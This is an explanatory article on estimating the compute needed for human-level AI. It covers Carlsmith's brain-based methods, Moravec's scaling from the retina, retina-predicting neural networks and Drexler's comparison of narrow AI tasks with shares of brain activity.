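# Estimating the Compute Needed for Human-Level AI from the Performance of Existing Systems

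## What does it mean to say that human-level AI needs a certain amount of compute?

Human-level artificial intelligence is a loose term for a machine that can do the mental work people do. Compute is the arithmetic a computer performs. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate how much compute such a machine would need. Much of the interest comes from forecasting, because someone who knew this amount and how fast computers were getting cheaper could estimate when suitable hardware would become affordable.

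The human brain is the obvious place to look for the figure. It contains about 86 billion neurons, weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. None of those numbers is an amount of computation, and converting them into one is difficult. One family of estimates counts the brain's parts and assigns an amount of computation to each. Another starts from machines that already do some of the brain's work and scales up from the compute used to run or train them.

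Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures how fast a computer performs it. A petaFLOP/s, or PFLOP/s, is 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Running a system and training it

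Running a trained system requires a certain amount of compute per second, while training it requires a certain total. A phone that captions a call, for example, must do enough arithmetic each second to keep up with the speaker. Developers first had to train the captioning software on a large amount of recorded speech, which takes about the same number of FLOP whether a thousand machines finish it in a day or one machine takes a thousand days.

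*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a survey written for Open Philanthropy, gives figures for ResNet-152, a program that sorts photographs into categories. The program uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. Running it at ten images a second, roughly the pace at which people recognise pictures, takes 10^11 FLOP/s. A V100, a graphics chip that delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, could in principle run a thousand copies at that pace. Training the program on one V100 would take 10^5 seconds, a little over a day, if the chip ran at full speed throughout.

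An estimate of the compute needed to run a human-level AI leaves open whether anyone can produce the software. Computing power is plainly not what limits simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans*, for example. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a modern graphics chip could simulate its nervous system. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could report no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, and the newer models described in the 2025 report reproduce specific behaviours.

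Training compute also partly measures how hard it is to obtain the software, because training uses arithmetic and data to produce a program that nobody would know how to write by hand. This can take a lot of compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about five million games. The hardware to run a system may therefore exist while the resources to train it remain well out of reach. Carlsmith (2020) stresses this point in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, cautioning against using the compute needed to run a system to predict when it will be built.

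A computer's performance also depends on its memory and bandwidth. A processor sits idle when it cannot store the numbers it needs or fetch them quickly enough. Zanichelli and colleagues compare NEC's Earth Simulator, a 2004 supercomputer, with the recent El Capitan, and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold between the two machines while memory grew only about 540-fold. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to make use of every FLOP/s. A real computer with the FLOP/s given in one of these estimates could still fall short if it lacked either.

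### Enough compute and the least that would do

Saying that a task "needs" 10^15 FLOP/s can mean that this rate is enough or that no lower rate would do. A single program that does the task at that rate shows that it is enough, but showing that the task requires it would mean ruling out every program that uses less, including programs nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one bridge across the river. Counting the bricks in that bridge gives you a number that is enough, but you still don't know how many fewer would have held. Most of the estimates are likewise upper bounds on the minimum compute.

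The amount of compute that is enough for a task can be far more than the minimum. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a great deal of brain activity to do what a chip does in one FLOP. Differences between machines can also be large. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report that the training compute needed to match a landmark image-recognition program of 2012 has since fallen about threefold a year, and cite an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern AI models. Over five years, those rates would reduce the compute needed by factors of roughly 240 and 7,800. A training figure taken from a real system is therefore an amount that was enough at the time, and it may be far more than is needed a few years later.

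When a machine performs a task, we know that its compute is enough for that task, but an estimate based on the brain is an upper bound only if the brain model behind it would work. Nobody has run that model, and if it omits something important, the estimate could be too low. The minimum also may not be far below the brain's own compute for every task. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If he is right, a sound brain estimate would be close to the true minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

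### Which tasks, which human, how fast

The answer also depends on what the machine has to match. Sorting photographs at human pace took 10^11 FLOP/s in the example above, but a program that matches humans at one narrow task is not a human-level mind. Carlsmith uses a much wider target, which is enough compute for any cognitive task the human brain can perform. Examples include solving a complex software problem in code within an hour, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week, and answering a new set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition perfectly within six hours. The compute has to be enough for each such task separately, but not for a single mind with every expert's skills at once.

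Learning also belongs on the list, since brains pick up new skills. A system whose knowledge stays fixed after training may take little compute to run partly because it doesn't learn while running.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine with broad human-level ability, do not settle what counts as human-level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets the milestone at a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests a machine's speed against that of a well-educated adult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues against the phrase "human-level" altogether, because people vary enormously and there is no agreed set of tasks or fixed budget of resources for comparing them. This objection is fair for a formal definition but less damaging to compute estimates, which are uncertain by factors of thousands, far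 more than human brains differ in size. The lack of an agreed task list and time limit matters more for these estimates than the variation among people.

Running compute is a rate, so the amount needed depends on how quickly the work must be done. Suppose a piece of work takes 10^18 FLOP. A machine that must finish in an hour needs about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, while one that has a week needs about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 168 times less. Some definitions of AGI include speed. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term in 1997, required systems to rival the brain in speed as well as complexity. *A Definition of AGI* assigns speed 10% of its total score and counts long "thinking" on simple tasks against the time limit. Someone willing to wait can drop the speed requirement and use a smaller computer.

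### Counting the brain's parts

Carlsmith sorts the ways of getting from a brain to a number of FLOP/s into four methods:

- The mechanistic method prices a model of the brain's cells and signals, detailed enough to reproduce what the brain can do.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, and scales the machine's cost up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to cap the figure, because physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information.
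- The communication method infers computing capacity from the amount of information the brain can move around.

The mechanistic method works from the bottom up, and Carlsmith gives it the most weight. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal, and each neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. One FLOP per arrival covers a simple model of the effect on the receiving neuron, and 100 FLOP allows for complications, so the range becomes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling when neurons fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10^11 neurons, gives the same range. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within it too, and doubts that the brain's other signalling mechanisms would add much.

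The estimate depends heavily on counting FLOPs per spike. If a model instead had to update every synapse once a millisecond, even one FLOP per update would come to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith judges overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and puts the probability that the task requires more than 10^21 below 10%. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses the 10^15 figure, but warns that brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any such number involves some translation.

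Whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's internal workings as well as its abilities, is a more demanding goal and gives higher figures. In a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated that simulating a network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, modelling the electrical behaviour along each neuron's branches would take 10^22, and tracking the cell's chemistry as well would take 10^25. Simulating individual molecules would take 10^43. The 10^18 figure looks like a mistake, because the roadmap's own inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per connection per step and 1,000 steps a second multiply to 10^19. Carlsmith also noticed the mismatch.

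*Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts' overview of the literature, reports published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s for the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities. Further neuroscience research has not yet settled how much computing power brain emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain", chiefly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy must include.

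### What happens when you count a chip's parts

We can test the bottom-up approach on a machine whose capacity is known. Carlsmith imagines applying it to a V100 without understanding how the chip works. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives an estimate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip actually delivers.

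Simulating old hardware can also take far more computation than the hardware itself did. One group modelled the 6502, a microprocessor that originally ran at about a million ticks a second, transistor by transistor. On a computer running at about a billion ticks a second, the simulated chip ran at a thousand, so each simulated tick took about a million ticks of the newer machine.

The V100 estimate is wrong because it counts transistors, many of which work together to perform a single multiplication. Someone who knew this would count multiplications instead. Nobody understands the brain this well. Neurons and synapses might be the right things to count, or they might be more like transistors, with thousands of them doing a job that software could do in a few steps. The analogy is imperfect because brain components do not map neatly onto chip components, and neurons have smaller working parts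 of their own. Carlsmith adds that an estimate based on a model of a poorly understood system can also be too low, if the model could not do what the system does. The example therefore does not prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is too high, but it shows that an estimate can be off by five orders of magnitude even if it counts the parts correctly.

The functional method, or task comparison, treats the brain and the machine as black boxes, so it avoids having to choose a level of biological detail. An engineer who could not read the V100's circuits could still time it on a job it does well, find that a familiar machine needs about 10^14 FLOP/s to match it, and get roughly the right answer. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this reasoning to the retina, and the engineer Eric Drexler later applied it to tasks such as speech recognition and translation. But the method requires knowing what a given part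 of the brain does, how well the machine does the same thing, and how closely that part resembles the rest of the brain. For these reasons, Carlsmith trusted the functional estimates less than the mechanistic ones. The retina is among the best candidates for meeting the first requirement, because neuroscientists understand its circuitry better than that of almost any other part of the nervous system.

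## How was the retina used to estimate the computing power of the whole brain?

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells respond to the image that falls on them and send signals through bipolar cells to ganglion cells. The fibres of about a million ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries the signals to the rest of the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways within the retina, so that signals from neighbouring parts of the image affect one another. The retina therefore does some visual processing before the signals leave the eye.

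Moravec, who worked on robot vision at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing power. The retina suited this purpose because it was well understood and did a job that robot vision programs could already approximate. It is also unusually easy to study. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, points out that its inputs and outputs are clearly defined, it keeps most of its function in a dish, and an experimenter can stimulate its whole input layer by shining a pattern of light on it. Meister explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* that deeper in the brain, researchers can record a cell's signals without knowing which features matter.

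### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, starts from the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals a difference in brightness within one patch of the image, either between neighbouring points or between one moment and the next. Moravec counted these signals as a million edge or motion detections per image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. That number is plausible because a program that looks for an edge by taking a weighted sum over a patch of seven by seven pixels performs 49 multiplications and 48 additions.

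He took the retina to process about ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. This gives:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, the unit Moravec used). The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. The conversion to FLOP/s is approximate because an instruction is not always an arithmetic operation, but the other uncertainties are much bigger.

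Some of the uncertainties lie in the retina figure itself. People can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, which would justify a faster rate than ten images a second. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, made a similar calculation with 100 additions per ganglion cell, repeated 100 times a second, and got 10^10 operations per second for the retina. Moravec's own inputs also varied. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, which would put the retina at several thousand MIPS, though he still wrote "over 1,000". He called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

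Estimates of the retina's size also differ. Carlsmith reports that Moravec used a weight of 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams. Most of the difference comes from the area. Moravec described a patch two centimetres wide, which would cover about 300 square millimetres if it were round, and Sarpeshkar used 2,500 square millimetres. If the retina weighs 0.4 grams, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy, and the estimate for the whole brain falls from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

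Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, rather than simulate each one.

### Scaling by neurons or by volume

Moravec made two lower estimates before arriving at 10^14. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. For *Mind Children* (1988), he started again from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. *The Universal Robot* expresses that estimate in the hardware of the time, as one Cray 2 supercomputer for the retina and ten thousand for the brain. In the 1990s he scaled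 by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose to 10^14.

Both versions used the same estimate for the retina, 10^9, so the tenfold increase came entirely from scaling by volume instead of neuron count. A current neuron count would make the difference larger. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 86 billion, a ratio of 860, which gives slightly less than 10^12 for the whole brain. Moravec's 10^13 implies a ratio of 10,000. Merkle, writing when estimates of the brain's neuron count ran from 10^10 to 10^12, allowed a ratio of anywhere from 100 to 10,000. The same retina estimate therefore gives about 10^12 when scaled by neuron count and 10^14 when scaled by volume.

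In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec and his readers, Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because retinal and brain tissue have different structures and face different constraints. He preferred to scale by neuron count, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But Sandberg's brain-to-retina ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 is lower than Moravec's 100,000, so it lowers the estimate, to between 10^12 and 10^13.

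Moravec replied that two small neurons take the same materials and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour the most computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a reasonable argument against treating all neurons as equal, but it does not establish that volume is the right measure. Scaling by volume assigns 1,000 instructions per second to the average brain neuron and ten to the average retinal neuron. Nobody had measured that hundredfold difference, which follows from the assumption that equal volumes of neural tissue do equal amounts of computation.

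### The check against computer chess

Moravec also used chess to support his estimate. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue's specialised chips as equivalent to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, a machine with 1/30 of the brain's computing power should play about as well as Kasparov, which Deep Blue did.

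The check is weak because nothing independent supports the 1/30 efficiency figure. If Moravec had kept his earlier estimate of 10^13, Deep Blue would have had about a third of the brain's power, and he could have supposed that a great champion uses a third of his brain efficiently when playing chess. An estimate of 10^16 would have required an efficiency of about 1/3,000, which does not sound absurd either for a skill that human brains did not evolve for.

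Later chess programs make the problem worse. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 analysis, estimates that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer processor (the 486-DX4), would match Kasparov. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish at about 3,000 on the Elo rating scale when limited to the speed of a 1997 personal computer, compared with about 2,800 for Kasparov that year. However, the experiment gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no computer of that era had.

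According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and 30 MIPS in 1995. If 30 MIPS is enough to match Kasparov and he plays with an efficiency of 1/30, his whole brain is equivalent to 900 MIPS, less than Moravec assigned to the retina alone. Lowering Kasparov's efficiency to about one part in three million would preserve the estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, but the chess result would then no longer test it. Deep Blue's speed reflected how chess programs worked in 1997 more than how much thinking chess requires.

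Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory. Computers of the time typically had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total, which at that ratio matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. As he acknowledged, people configure computers to respond on human timescales, so the ratio depends partly on how quickly users want a response.

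### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Moravec priced the retina as a detector of edges and motion, but neuroscientists have since catalogued many other things it does. Some ganglion cells respond to movement in only one direction. Others fire when an object moves differently from its background, or signal that an expected flash has failed to appear. The list looks expensive, but Meister argues that one fairly simple model explains most of it. In its basic form, the output G of a ganglion cell is:

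G = Σ wᵢ N(Kᵢ ∗ S)

Here S is the changing pattern of light, and Kᵢ is a filter that describes how bipolar cell i weights that pattern over space and time. The function N typically passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, and wᵢ is the strength of each bipolar cell's contribution. Changing the filters and weights, and adding a similar term for amacrine cells where necessary, reproduces most of the behaviours above, so the extra functions don't necessarily require entirely new machinery. The roughly 40 types of ganglion cell don't multiply Moravec's total either, because his million fibres already include every type. However, his estimate of 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre could be wrong.

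Carlsmith took newer compute figures from two neural networks trained to predict the firing of ganglion cells. One is a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Maheswaranathan, Baccus and colleagues trained it on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, the retina's own responses to repeated showings of the same film correlate at about 0.8. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. Batty and colleagues trained it on primate cells, and it captured around 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

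Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* breaks down the compute used by the convolutional network. Its input is a film of 50 by 50 pixels at 40 points in time, 10 milliseconds apart. The first layer takes 1.87 × 10^8 FLOP per time step, the second about 10^7, and the last about 10^4 for each ganglion cell. At 100 steps a second, predicting a single cell's response takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Additional cells can share the first two layers, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s in total, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell.

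Carlsmith used this shared figure, which comes to 10^13 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells, though he was unsure how many cells to assume. Without any sharing, the same network gives an estimate of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the retina. Running the filters over an image with one pixel for each of the retina's five million cones, the cells that detect light in bright conditions, would take about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The recurrent network gives 10^14 FLOP/s, on Carlsmith's cautious assumption that each ganglion cell needs its own copy.

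Carlsmith then scaled all three retina figures up to the brain in several ways:

| Scaled by | Brain-to-retina ratio | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the convolutional network's 10^13 | From the recurrent network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
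| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Moravec's figure leads to an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and the networks lead to 10^16 to 10^20. The choice of network and the choice of scaling both matter, but the ranges don't overlap because the network-based estimates of the retina's compute are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's.

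### Why the networks cost so much more

Most of the convolutional network's factor comes from its first layer. Each unit in that layer applies a filter that covers 15 by 15 pixels at 40 points in time. This takes 9,000 multiplications and about as many additions, which is 180 times Moravec's 100 instructions. If 2,500 ganglion cells share the network, it has about four of these units per cell. It also updates 100 times a second, while Moravec assumed ten. Multiplying 180 by 4 and by 10 gives 7,200, and the remaining layers bring the total close to 9,000.

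Some of this extra computation goes toward a harder task. Moravec wanted a program that finds edges and movement, which is all a robot needs in order to see. The networks have to predict how strongly particular cells fire in each hundredth of a second, including any quirks in the response that may be of no use to the animal.

The rest of the computation may be unnecessary, because the researchers built these networks to predict well and had little reason to make them efficient. If a filter could be split into one pattern in space and one in time, it would need 265 multiplications instead of 9,000, though tests would have to show whether the network's predictions stayed accurate. Baccus thought that a fairly small network would probably be enough for the retina, and that his own could be simpler if it included some of the nonlinear mechanisms found in real cells. Carlsmith also compared the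 network with image classifiers, some of which use about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. These classifiers take in colour images with 20 times as many pixels as the network's input, and must find edges as part of recognising objects, so it would be odd if the retina's simpler job required more computation.

Estimates based on these networks could also be too low. Baccus noted that his group had not tested the model in dim light or during rapid changes between bright and dim, and had not checked whether it reproduced correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information. A high average score can also hide a serious failure. Baccus said that the correlation used to score the model might barely change if it missed a tiger in the bushes. Retinal implants work too poorly to settle the question. Meister blames the connection between the electrodes and the optic nerve,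 and says that people in the field generally think they could compute the right signals if they could deliver them.

More recent models predict retinal responses better, but they do little to establish the minimum computation needed. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes deep networks as the most successful models of these responses and attributes their flexibility to their large number of parameters. In *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025) let the first layer multiply pairs of inputs as well as add them. On the salamander recordings, this raised the correlation of the Maheswaranathan network from 0.72 to 0.75, close to the retina's own 0.80. In an older, simpler network, the same change matched the original accuracy with about half the training data.

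This reduces the number of recordings needed, which are hard to collect, but not the compute needed to run the network. A filter with 27 inputs has 28 parameters in an ordinary network. Including every product of two inputs raises the number to 406, so each filter takes more compute to run, and so does the whole network unless it uses fewer filters.

One of Carlsmith's worries was that researchers had trained the networks on a very narrow range of images. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* is reassuring on this point. Its deep network, trained only on natural films, learned to predict the signals that the eye sends to the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain. The network also reproduced well-known responses to flickering light and moving bars, which were not in its training data.

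In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) took an approach more like Moravec's. They trained a network of spiking neurons to do a useful task, predicting what a natural scene would look like about 100 milliseconds later, under constraints resembling the retina's limited energy supply. The network developed several of the retina's known behaviours, including anticipating motion and responding to a missing flash, and predicted how real ganglion cells respond. This suggests that many of the functions Moravec left out could come from one efficient process, in which case a full model of the retina might need far less compute than the 2019 network. The result doesn't provide a FLOP/s figure for the human retina, though.

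Carlsmith treated the range of 10^16 to 10^20 as weak evidence that the brain might need more compute than his mechanistic estimates suggest. That seems about right, because the networks predicted retinal signals fairly well under the conditions tested using a large amount of compute, but their success gives little reason to think that so much is necessary.

### Is the retina typical of the brain?

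An estimate for the retina, however accurate, can be extended to the whole brain only if the rest of the brain resembles the retina. Moravec stated this assumption in *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay published by Edge, where he wrote that all the brain's neurons seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system.

Energy use offers a rough test of scaling from the retina to the brain by weight. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina. If the retina weighs 0.4 grams, the brain is also about 4,000 times as heavy, so the two use about the same energy per gram. If it weighs 0.02 grams, as Moravec thought, the retina uses about 20 times as much energy per gram as the brain, and scaling by weight overestimates the brain's computing power. Eric Drexler likewise presumed that an active retina has more neural activity per unit of volume than typical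 brain tissue. Energy use is an imperfect guide to computation, because the retina uses some of its energy to detect light.

The retina and the brain differ more clearly in their wiring. The retina has about a billion synapses among 100 million neurons, an average of ten per neuron, while the brain averages 1,000 or more. Baccus pointed out that a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can have tens of thousands of inputs. If computation depends on connections, it makes the most sense to scale by synapses, which gives the highest estimate in the table.

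Signals in the retina also flow mostly one way, from the light-sensitive cells to the optic nerve, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. Baccus called this perhaps the trickiest difference. Feedback might make timing matter to within a millisecond, in which case a model that updates every 10 milliseconds would need ten times as many steps. He expected software could track the timing without simulating the biology in detail.

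The retina probably also learns less than the rest of the brain. It adapts to changes in light, but Meister said that researchers had looked for more sophisticated learning, such as storing images, and had not found it. Carlsmith considered this difference especially important. Learning may still require only modest extra compute. Three of the experts he consulted favoured estimates close to the compute used by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which needs roughly twice as much as running a network without learning. A factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties, but nobody knows whether the brain learns in a comparable way.

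The retina is still complex. It has over 100 types of cell and uses most of the brain's known chemical messengers, and Baccus observed that several computations once attributed to the cortex turned out to happen first in the eye. When asked whether modelling a neuron in the cortex would take about as much compute as modelling one in the retina, he answered "maybe", and he thought that a comparison by volume might work.

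Moravec recognized that his estimate could be too high or too low. Vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent so that light can reach its light-detecting cells. If brain tissue without that constraint evolved better solutions, the estimate is too low. Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to put an upper limit on how hard it is to simulate the brain. He expected human-level AI to need less computing power than that, because the brain uses many noisy neurons to represent a single quantity that a chip can store exactly.

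## How can a narrow AI task bound the compute equivalent to a whole brain?

By the late 2010s, programs could do much more of the brain's work than detect edges. Neural networks could label photographs, transcribe speech and translate text, on some tests about as well as people. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) scaled up from these three tasks and concluded that a computer performing 1 PFLOP/s probably has at least ten times the capacity of a human brain. The estimate takes up nine pages near the end of a long report on the idea that advanced AI may arrive as a collection of specialised services instead of a single humanlike agent.

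Drexler chose 1 PFLOP/s because a laboratory could afford it. In 2017 the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced a machine rated at 0.96 PFLOP/s for $150,000. At the time, a high-end gaming chip delivered about 0.01 PFLOP/s and a top supercomputer about 100 PFLOP/s. If matching the brain's capacity cost more than a laboratory could afford, the first human-level software might run slower than a person. If it cost less, the software could work at superhuman speed from the start, as Drexler expected.

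### Comparing a share of a computer with a share of a brain

The method starts with a task that a neural network does about as well as people do. The network uses C FLOP/s to do the task at human speed, so the task occupies a fraction C/10^15 of a 1 PFLOP/s machine.

The next step is to estimate the share of a brain that the same task would occupy. Drexler measures the brain's work by its "immediate neural activity", which he defines informally as the activity at a given moment that a brain could potentially apply to a task. The term covers information processing of any kind, but it excludes the formation of long-term memories. The brain fraction, f, is the activity a brain would need for the machine's task, divided by the activity of the whole brain at that moment. The ratio of the two shares is:

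R = f / (C / 10^15)

Image classification, for example, requires about 10^10 FLOP/s by Drexler's figures. That is 10^-5 of the machine's capacity, so the machine could run 100,000 copies of the classifier at once. If the same task would take up 10^-3 of a brain's capacity, the brain could run only 1,000 copies. The machine would then have 100 times the brain's capacity, so R would be 100.

The same inputs also give a figure in FLOP/s. If a thousandth of the brain can do what a computer does with 10^10 FLOP/s, the whole brain is equivalent to a thousand times as much, or 10^13 FLOP/s. In general:

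brain-equivalent compute = C / f

This equals 10^15 / R. The 1 PFLOP/s machine is only a reference point, so using a different one would change R but not the brain-equivalent compute.

Drexler considers it dubious to convert spikes into FLOP, as bottom-up estimates do. His method avoids the conversion by using ratios, dividing FLOP/s by FLOP/s and brain activity by brain activity. Whatever a synapse does when a spike arrives counts in both the numerator and the denominator of the brain fraction, so it largely cancels out. He expects some faults of FLOP/s as a measure of hardware, such as its neglect of memory bandwidth, to cancel in the same way. The method still has to link brains to machines, and it does so by assuming that a task such as labelling ten images a second is the same amount of work for a chip and for a cortex. Most of the doubts about the argument concern this assumption.

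The brain fraction f also refers to the machine's task, which is usually narrower than what a person does. Given a photograph of a dog, the classifier only picks one of 1,000 labels, while a person also notices how far away the dog is and whether it looks friendly. Much of the person's brain may be active, but f includes only the part that would be enough to pick the label. No brain does only that task, so nobody can measure f directly.

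### The three tasks

For images, Drexler used a classifier from Google's Inception family running at ten images a second. The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain, and he supposed that the equivalent of 1% of it could do the classifier's work. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives a brain fraction of 10^-3.

The speech system was Baidu's Deep Speech 2, transcribing one speaker in real time. Drexler thought the areas of cortex relevant to hearing and word meaning probably make up more than 1% of the brain. He supposed transcription would need 10% of them, which again gives 10^-3 of the brain.

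Translation was harder to assign to a brain region. Drexler considered Google's neural translation system translating one sentence per second, and found it plausible that people devote as much as 1% of their brain activity to the parts of translation the system handles. Those parts include vocabulary, syntax and idiom, but not any broader understanding of the text. One version of the system translates between many languages through what looks like a shared representation of meaning, which he took as a sign that the task has some depth.

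| Task | Machine-task cost C (FLOP/s) | Share of 1 PFLOP/s | Brain fraction f | R | Brain-equivalent compute (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Speech recognition | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Translation | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 |

As a cross-check, he converted Moravec's estimate for the brain into an R of about 10, and thought adjusting for the retina's high activity would raise it above 100. His values of R therefore range from 10 to 1,000, which puts the brain between 10^12 and 10^14 FLOP/s.

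Drexler writes that the ratio (R) of the capacity of a 1 PFLOP/s machine to that of the brain is about 10 or more. An R of 10 means that the brain is equivalent to 0.1 PFLOP/s, and a higher R means that it is equivalent to less. Some readers have understood the ratio the wrong way round, as if matching a brain took 10 PFLOP/s or more. AI Impacts correctly summarises the result as a brain capacity below 1 PFLOP/s.

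Drexler also expressed other people's estimates as values of R. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate gives an R of 0.1, which makes the brain equivalent to ten of these machines. Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation figures range from 1 for a simplified model of neural populations to 10^-7 for detailed electrophysiology. All of these estimates rely on the kind of conversion that Drexler was trying to avoid.

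### How small would the brain fraction have to be?

Drexler presents his brain fractions as judgements and invites readers to substitute their own. His conclusion would be overturned if f were small enough to match the task's share of a 1 PFLOP/s machine, because R would then be 1 and the machine would only equal the brain. These break-even values, listed in the third column of the table, are 10^-5 for images, 10^-6 for speech and 10^-4 for translation.

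If activity were spread evenly through a 1.5-kilogram brain, those fractions would correspond to 15 milligrams of tissue for images, 1.5 milligrams for speech and 150 milligrams for translation. Anyone who thinks the brain has more capacity than the machine must believe that even less tissue could do each job at full speed. For images, that means less than a ten-thousandth of the visual cortex.

A low brain fraction raises the estimate, because f is in the denominator. This may seem backwards, since a small f sounds like a modest claim about the brain. But if a tiny piece of brain can match the machine, then the brain has room for a great many such pieces and must be very powerful. With a machine-task cost of 10^10 FLOP/s, the image case works out as follows:

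| Brain fraction f | Brain-equivalent compute (FLOP/s) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-1 | 10^11 | 10,000 |
| 10^-2 | 10^12 | 1,000 |
| 10^-3 | 10^13 | 100 |
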